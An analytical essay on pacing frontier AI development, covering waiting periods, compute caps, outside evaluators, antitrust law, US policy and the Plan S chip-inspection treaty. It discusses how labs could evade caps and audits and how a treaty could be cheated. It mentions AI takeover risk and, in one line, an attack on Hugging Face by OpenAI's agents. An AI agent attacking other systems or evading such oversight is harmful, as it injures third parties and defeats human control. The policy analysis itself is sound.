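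Postponing a training run slows a lab much less if research continues, because the lab's methods keep improving. A run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of discoveries, so it should produce a better model than the one the lab had planned. The lab mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the delay. As a simplified example, if that model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would set the lab back about two and a half days, which is within Lifland's range.

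Lifland (2026) calls these unused discoveries a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Capabilities may jump when training resumes, and a rival may steal the methods before then.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. Making customers wait six more weeks for a better model is a real commercial sacrifice, even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only days. If those days were the only benefit, the sacrifice would not be worth it for Anthropic.

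All of Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The results also depend on AI labour coming to contribute heavily to research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that research depends only on computing power for experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and a waiting period would have no effect.

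### Whether Anthropic offered enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of its Claude models before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control, so the waits would total 84 days. He thinks even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the company makes no progress during the waits. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

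That principle is decisive only for someone who shares his estimate of the danger and doubts that a less careful lab would take Anthropic's place. But Anthropic could probably have offered more without accepting that principle. In November its best model was about two and a half months ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch's index. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait would use up two to four weeks of such a lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of it by the time AI matched the best researchers, and all of it by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei therefore has a competitive reason to want the longer wait required by law, but Anthropic might have been able to wait a month voluntarily and still keep its lead.

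Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the offer's premise that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best practices Anthropic aspires to are "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states go further, that labs should stay liable for harm, and that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

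### Checking a wait or a training delay

An auditor checking a waiting period has to know which model each of the lab's internal jobs uses, and that no chips are missing from the records. Lifland says a lab could cheat by running the new model on hidden chips, by releasing it and then bringing in research that outsiders had done with it, or by using a competitor's new model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so under that wording a lab could improve its models in small steps and argue that none of them counted.

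A large training run occupies many chips for a long time, so it is harder to hide than the use of a particular model. But a later start date doesn't prove that a lab has slowed down. One commenter on a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question without relying on a whistleblower.

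### Caps on computing power

Larsen and Dean propose that a lab show how it uses its computing power in four steps:

1. The lab logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capability research from everything else. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capability research.
3. The lab publishes the share of computing power that each activity used, perhaps every two weeks.
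4. An outside auditor checks the records.

In their example, a lab starts with 64% of its computing power in capability research and 19% serving customers. It then shifts computing power between the two, so that about 19% goes to capability research and 51% to customers. The lab can earn money from the chips it takes away from research, so a cap is easier to bear than it would be if those chips sat idle.

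Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% would slow research to about 52% of its former speed by Greenblatt's formula, if labour stayed the same. But AI agents also run on this computing power, so labour would shrink too, and research could fall to as little as 23% of its former speed. If the lab's total computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, growth would undo the cut in a little over a year, when 15% of the new total would match the old 64%. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a limit that would not grow, such as a tenth of the lab's computing budget at the end of 2026.

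A lab might evade a cap by misreporting its work, labelling capability research as safety research, or using computers that the records don't cover. In a longer version of their proposal, published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the lab's total computing power, a lab capped at 15% might be using 21%.

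*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes an option meant to avoid disputes over what counts as safety research. It requires a lab to give at least 70% of its computing power to customers and 25% to research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. A lab that disguised capability research as safety work would be sharing it with its competitors, though foreign labs could read it too.

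*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes another design, which combines a hard cap on a lab's research with a tax that rises as the lab approaches the cap. The design also limits the size of any single training run, in case the lab hides some of its research.

Whether a cap or a waiting period works better depends partly on what is speeding up research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which would favour limits on AI labour. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have had reason to give its faster researchers more computing power. If he is right, a waiting period would leave much of the acceleration in place.

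elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally have both. A cap slows research immediately. A waiting period has little effect while people do most of the research, but it becomes more important as AI takes over.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Amodei prefers a slowdown that depends on the model. In a passage Lifland quotes, he proposes blocking the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This would probably require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lab would test its model and write the case, and outside auditors would decide whether it was convincing. If they rejected it, the lab would have to stop until it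 had answered their objections.

A gate of this kind delays a lab only briefly if its model is safe but can hold it up indefinitely if the model is not, so nobody can estimate the delay in advance. OpenAI applied a similar test when it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, but only at the point of release.

Westover thinks such gates would act too late. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that might be weaker than expected. A thief could also steal a lab's methods before the lab built anything an auditor would block. His other main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and labs might carry on as before with official approval. He also recognises that auditors could hold up development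 for too long.

In August, though, Lifland and colleagues had called a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. It would take longer to prepare than a cap or a waiting period. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk a month, but a lab that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of more than 11%. The group therefore disagrees with Amodei largely about timing. It wants simple limits now, and detailed judgements of risk once assessors can make them reliably. A government could combine the two, using a cap to set the ordinary pace and risk assessments to stop individual models.

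### Pacing or pausing

A full pause is the easiest limit to define. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring a lab to use all its computing power to serve customers, so any research job would be a breach.

Deciding when to pause is harder. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict when extra time will be most valuable, and that a lab that stops too early also learns less about when that moment will come. It recommends limits that regulators can tighten or loosen. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries that whoever pauses may resume in a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development to what institutions can handle, but admits that supporters of pacing have not agreed on what it means in practice.

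Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China does not join. The benefits also count against slower pacing, though less strongly. His confidence in safety is the main point of dispute.

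Lifland thinks researchers need many years, far longer than America's lead over China, to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as the United States could without losing.

A single lab could try something similar. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause. The lab stops frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments, and moves staff to alignment and products. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and resumes if other labs do not follow. This limits what the lab can lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, a firm that slowed down without a response lost only about 1.5%. But a competitor who expects the lab to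 resume soon has less reason to join it.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. Katja Grace (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026) compares them to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. The decades-long American ban on trials of strep A vaccines suggests that the fear has some basis. But far more users and investors would press for AI work to resume.

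### What the time is for

The time a lab gains reduces the danger only if people use it well. Westover wants labs to secure their models and methods against theft by states, and to do alignment research that adds little to capabilities. Westover also wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment while governments try to agree on an international ban that would last until AI could be built safely. Larsen and Dean expect that even the year gained from a 15% cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to establish more durable rules.

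Anthropic wants its six-week delay mainly to improve alignment and secure its model weights. The Straits Times reports that the delay had already helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. There was plenty to fix, though the count doesn't measure how serious the problems were. This work may be worth more than the two or three days by which the delay holds back dangerous capabilities.

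Safety research also needs computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether labs should take it from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers and doing more of the safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower, without delaying any capability. Within the same limits on lost service and delay, the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

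Gan's model allows only a limited delay, so its result doesn't show that slowing down is useless. Gan's earlier work found that much longer delays could reduce the risk far more. But the model does suggest that a lab with a few extra weeks should pay close attention to how much computing power its safety teams receive. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the chips taken from capability research go to customers, which helps the lab's finances, but Gan's model suggests that safety researchers should get more of them.

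### What a lab needs before it slows down

Someone inside the lab must have the authority to stop a training run without first persuading the executives responsible for the launch. The lab also needs software that carries out the order. In September, OpenAI's alarm worked, but its automatic shutdown failed. A waiting period similarly needs an access control that stops research teams from using the new model until the period ends, so that compliance does not depend on each employee remembering the rule.

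Moving staff can slow research as well as strengthen safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the employees Anthropic moved had done a tenth of the work in its capability research. By Greenblatt's formula, that research would slow by almost 6%, or about three weeks over a year. The true effect may be smaller if AI agents already do much of the work, and it would disappear if the company hired replacements. A lab that wants the slowdown to last also has to limit hiring in its capability teams.

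A lab could publish the conditions under which it will stop, and how long it expects a stop to last, so that investors know the rules before they buy. Dean and Larsen want labs to include their use of computing power in financial disclosures, mainly because false statements there carry legal liability. Shareholders could then also see how much computing power goes to safety, and would have less reason to treat a planned delay as a sign that something had gone wrong.

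## What it would take to bind rivals to a common pace

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic carried on. A common rule would have applied to both, but it would need five things that no lab can provide alone: a measurable limit, a way to check that labs keep to it, a penalty for those that don't, legal permission for labs to follow it together, and coverage of every serious rival.

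Each of the three steps Amodei proposed in September would supply part of what a common pace requires. Embedded evaluators would do the checking. Coordination among democracies would set the limit, and governments would have to add the penalty and the permission. Global coordination would extend the rule to China. He wrote that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that some would be much harder than others.

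### A limit, a check and a penalty

A limit is measurable if two people who distrust each other would reach the same answer from the same records. Unlike a ban on "unsafe" models, a cap on the share of computing power used for research comes fairly close to meeting this standard, though auditors still have to decide which jobs count as research.

The penalty has to grow as checking gets worse. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, racing pays 1 more than restraint if the rival holds back and 2 more if the rival races. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch a breach and *P* the penalty. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if

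*qP* > 2.

A penalty just above 2 is therefore enough if inspectors catch every breach, but the penalty must exceed 10 if they catch one in five. Improving monitoring is often easier than raising the penalty, since a government may hesitate to impose one that would ruin a company.

### What Anthropic's evaluators have been allowed to see

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the team had six members. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's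 AI Security Institute.

METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

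The first results came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also cautioned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

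The redactions show a problem for any agreement between labs. A rival deciding whether to hold back wants proof that Anthropic is holding back too, but the proof may contain research that would help the rival go faster. An evaluator can get around this by seeing everything and publishing only a verdict. That works if the rival trusts the evaluator, so it matters whether METR is willing to contradict Anthropic. It has mildly done so at least once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

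Anthropic's arrangement covers one lab. Altman had praised the idea of evaluators, but IT之家 noted on October 19 that OpenAI had announced no plan to admit them. METR had read thousands of logs to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Such an investigation explains what went wrong, but it doesn't give competitors the information they need about what the lab is training now.

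Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argues that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Accenture meets that standard less clearly than METR does, because it announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

### Why bank examiners have more power

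Anthropic compares its evaluators, such as METR, to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks admit their supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. American bank regulators can demand records, order a bank to stop a practice and remove its executives. METR can publish a critical report, but it has none of these powers, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

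Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one. He likens the plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's misleading accounts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the arrangement Anthropic announced a month later, since Andersen earned large fees from Enron and METR receives none from Anthropic, but the prospect of a future job could still tempt evaluators. Banking law offers a partial remedy by making senior American examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

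Even examiners with legal powers can fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had seen serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Evaluators at an AI lab would have less time, so a law should specify in advance what happens when they report a breach. For example, the lab might have to suspend the training run until it had answered the report.

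### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

Two labs that privately agreed to do less research could be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. An agreement to release models later, or to make them less capable, could count as one because it would reduce what customers can buy. Prosecutors can seek prison sentences of up to ten years for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

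Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because, it argued, price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition and a trade association could not overrule it. A lab that defended a speed limit agreed with its rivals by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

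Companies have also faced antitrust action for agreeing to slow technical progress. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled by promising not to. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A judge might find it decisive that AI labs would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protected it, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

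Labs can do a good deal without permission. Each may slow down on its own, even in the hope that others will follow. Labs may also lobby together for a law, since American courts protect lobbying as a form of petition to the government. Shared technical standards, such as how to test a model for hacking skills, are often lawful too. Agreeing to common limits on research or release dates is legally riskier, and Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

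That support could take several forms. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private parties and state governments could still sue. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the covid pandemic, but it would be an odd fit for AI because Congress wrote the act mainly to increase production. A new exemption from Congress would be safer. It could cover only speed and safety, require an official at every meeting and expire after a few years, which would make it harder for the labs to use the exemption to fix prices.

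A direct government order would be simpler still. If the law set the limit, labs could follow it without making an agreement with their rivals. A common pace would therefore be possible without the antitrust exemption Sacks opposes, but he also opposes a federal approval process.

### What the White House Accord asks of the labs

The nearest thing to a common American rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI's president signed for his company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company should set up:

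1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They should also keep the model from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

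This structure is sensible, and banks have a similar one. The second layer ought to find faults like the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to develop standards.

However, the accord contains almost nothing that would bind rivals. It sets no limit on speed and no penalty. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, have not signed it, and neither has any Chinese lab. Gan's model of the race suggests that safety controls of this sort will not slow it.

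The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", though the text mentions that laws or regulations may follow.

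An earlier federal measure shows how such rules can be weakened. In the spring the White House drafted an order for the government to examine powerful models for 90 days. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, and the version he signed in June allows 30 days, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Fortune (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that Trump said he rejected the earlier text because he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. A mandatory 90-day review would have worked rather like a speed limit on releases for all the labs.

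### State laws and bills in Congress

Three American states have gone further than the federal government. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares New York's law with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill in the last row.

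| Measure | Status | Main duties of large developers | Outside audit | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Four layers of control | Yes, on the company's terms | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | None |
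| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026, not passed | Build no superintelligence or listed "precursor" systems | Oversight by a new federal department | Pause on advanced development |

The state laws make it easier to check what labs are doing, but their penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That may be enough to make a company file a report on time. If a state ever limited the speed of development, a fine that size would not deter a lab that stood to gain billions by breaking the limit.

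The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw the model from the European market. But the Commission can't stop a lab in California from using that model internally to build the next one.

Amodei wants an American law that could bind rivals to a common pace. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on his first call for this kind of government power in June. By November he wanted the government to be able to stop internal training as well as releases, through a "well-defined administrative process" that would prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit. But he expects officials to face disputed judgement calls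 while the science of risk assessment is immature.

Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law replaces the state ones. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want it to set a minimum that states may exceed. A uniform federal law would be easier for labs to follow. But a weak one that replaced stronger state laws would require very little of any lab.

The Sanders and Casar bill is the only measure in the table that would restrict speed, and its definitions are its weak point. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the traits listed in the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban would have to distinguish an AI that builds its successor from one that helps an engineer write code, and a waiting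 period may be easier to enforce. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) notes that strong legislation would still need Trump's signature.

### Washington, Beijing and London

American policy towards China has moved, unevenly, from pure rivalry to talks. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the administration's action plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" and sought to win it by leaving companies alone. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after a summit that September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel. But days later Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on safety, according to The Star's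 *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump afterwards spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

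An incident channel can help in an assurance game even though it doesn't limit anything. A government that learns about an accident from its rival is less likely to mistake it for an attack, and officials who exchange reports get some practice in checking them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they froze the number of their missile launchers.

Export controls complicate the third step. Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China while "holding the line" on chips. China has complained of a "Cold War tactic". The Decoder, a technology news site, described Amodei's June essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing" because it envisaged cooperation mainly among democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies. Chinese officials have an understandable reason to refuse such a deal, since a joint slowdown under existing controls could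 keep China in second place. American negotiators could offer something in return, such as chips for data centres that admit inspectors. That would give up part of the advantage Parrack considers most valuable, so they would first need to be confident in the inspections.

Britain is trying a broader and looser approach. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both China and the United States, but its declarations are not legally binding, and none of the four subjects is a limit on speed. The compact might produce common definitions and reporting habits that a later treaty could use.

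*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

### Plan S and the inspection of chips

The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Lifland calls it Plan S and lists it among the deals Washington could propose to Beijing. It would do much more than set a common pace. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would monitor training above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the permitted maximum. People could keep using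 existing models. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

The limits are set in units of computation because computation leaves physical traces. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, so governments can count chips as they leave the factory. Large data centres show up in satellite images and on electricity bills. Inspectors can visit them and compare serial numbers with the factory's records to look for missing chips. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

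Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A lab saves copies of its model at intervals during training, along with a record of the steps between them. Inspectors pick some intervals at random and repeat the computation to see whether it leads from one copy to the next. If 5% of the records are false and the inspectors test 60 intervals, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). They would have to use computers that both sides trust, because spies would want to steal the copies.

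Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that serve customers can mostly work in small groups, while a big training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. This check has become less reliable as labs have used more reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

Small clusters could stay hidden. Plan S requires the registration and monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret group of 16 would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would need only a month, and would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. The treaty therefore depends on accounting for chips in the thousands, including those that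 smugglers have already moved.

Better methods would weaken the limits. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years the 16 hidden chips could do in under seven months what once took them five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. But research can consist of a few people with a whiteboard, and the only ways to detect it are interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposal, and that advances in AI could undermine it.

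A milder treaty that only slowed both countries would be less demanding in one way, because a small hidden cluster matters less when the legal projects are far ahead of it. But inspectors would have to tell whether permitted frontier training had slightly exceeded the limit, which is harder than detecting training where none is allowed.

### Cheating, entrenched incumbents and the power to say no

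Somebody would probably cheat on a common limit. Whether that ruins the agreement depends on how much the cheater can gain before the others notice. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a six-month delay in detection gives the cheater a three-month lead. If inspectors cut the delay to one month, the same calculation gives a lead of two weeks, which few governments would consider worth losing the agreement for. This argument is weaker if AI research is improving itself so fast that two weeks matter a great deal. Limits would then have to start before research reaches that speed.

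Karpf suspects that the rules would mainly protect Anthropic, which proposed them. In his view, every proposal in Amodei's plan benefits the company, which wants the government to require tests and audits it already performs. The suspicion is reasonable, but lawmakers can address it without abandoning the rules. They can have public officials write the standards, and they can exempt small developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold. Lawfare notes that Amodei himself has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on companies that are not at the frontier. However, a start-up that reached the threshold would face heavy costs just as it became a serious competitor.

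A government could abuse the power to block a model. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's political movement, and a president with that power might be tempted to hold up a critic's model while approving a friend's. Published criteria, deadlines and appeals to a court would make such abuse harder, though courts tend to defer to the executive once it invokes national security. A numerical rule, such as a cap on computing power, leaves officials less discretion than a judgement about whether a model is safe. Having no rule also concentrates power, because the heads of a few companies then decide how much risk everyone else will bear.

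A common pace would also postpone some benefits, including medicines that people need now. The extent of the delay would depend on the limit. A cap on capability research leaves existing models in use and can free chips to run them, so hospitals and laboratories might get more AI in the short run. Plan S would delay more benefits, because it would prevent better general models for as long as it lasted and would make some scientific work illegal. Lawmakers could give any limit an expiry date, so that its supporters had to show every few years that the extra time was still reducing the danger, but the labs could then wait for the limit to expire.
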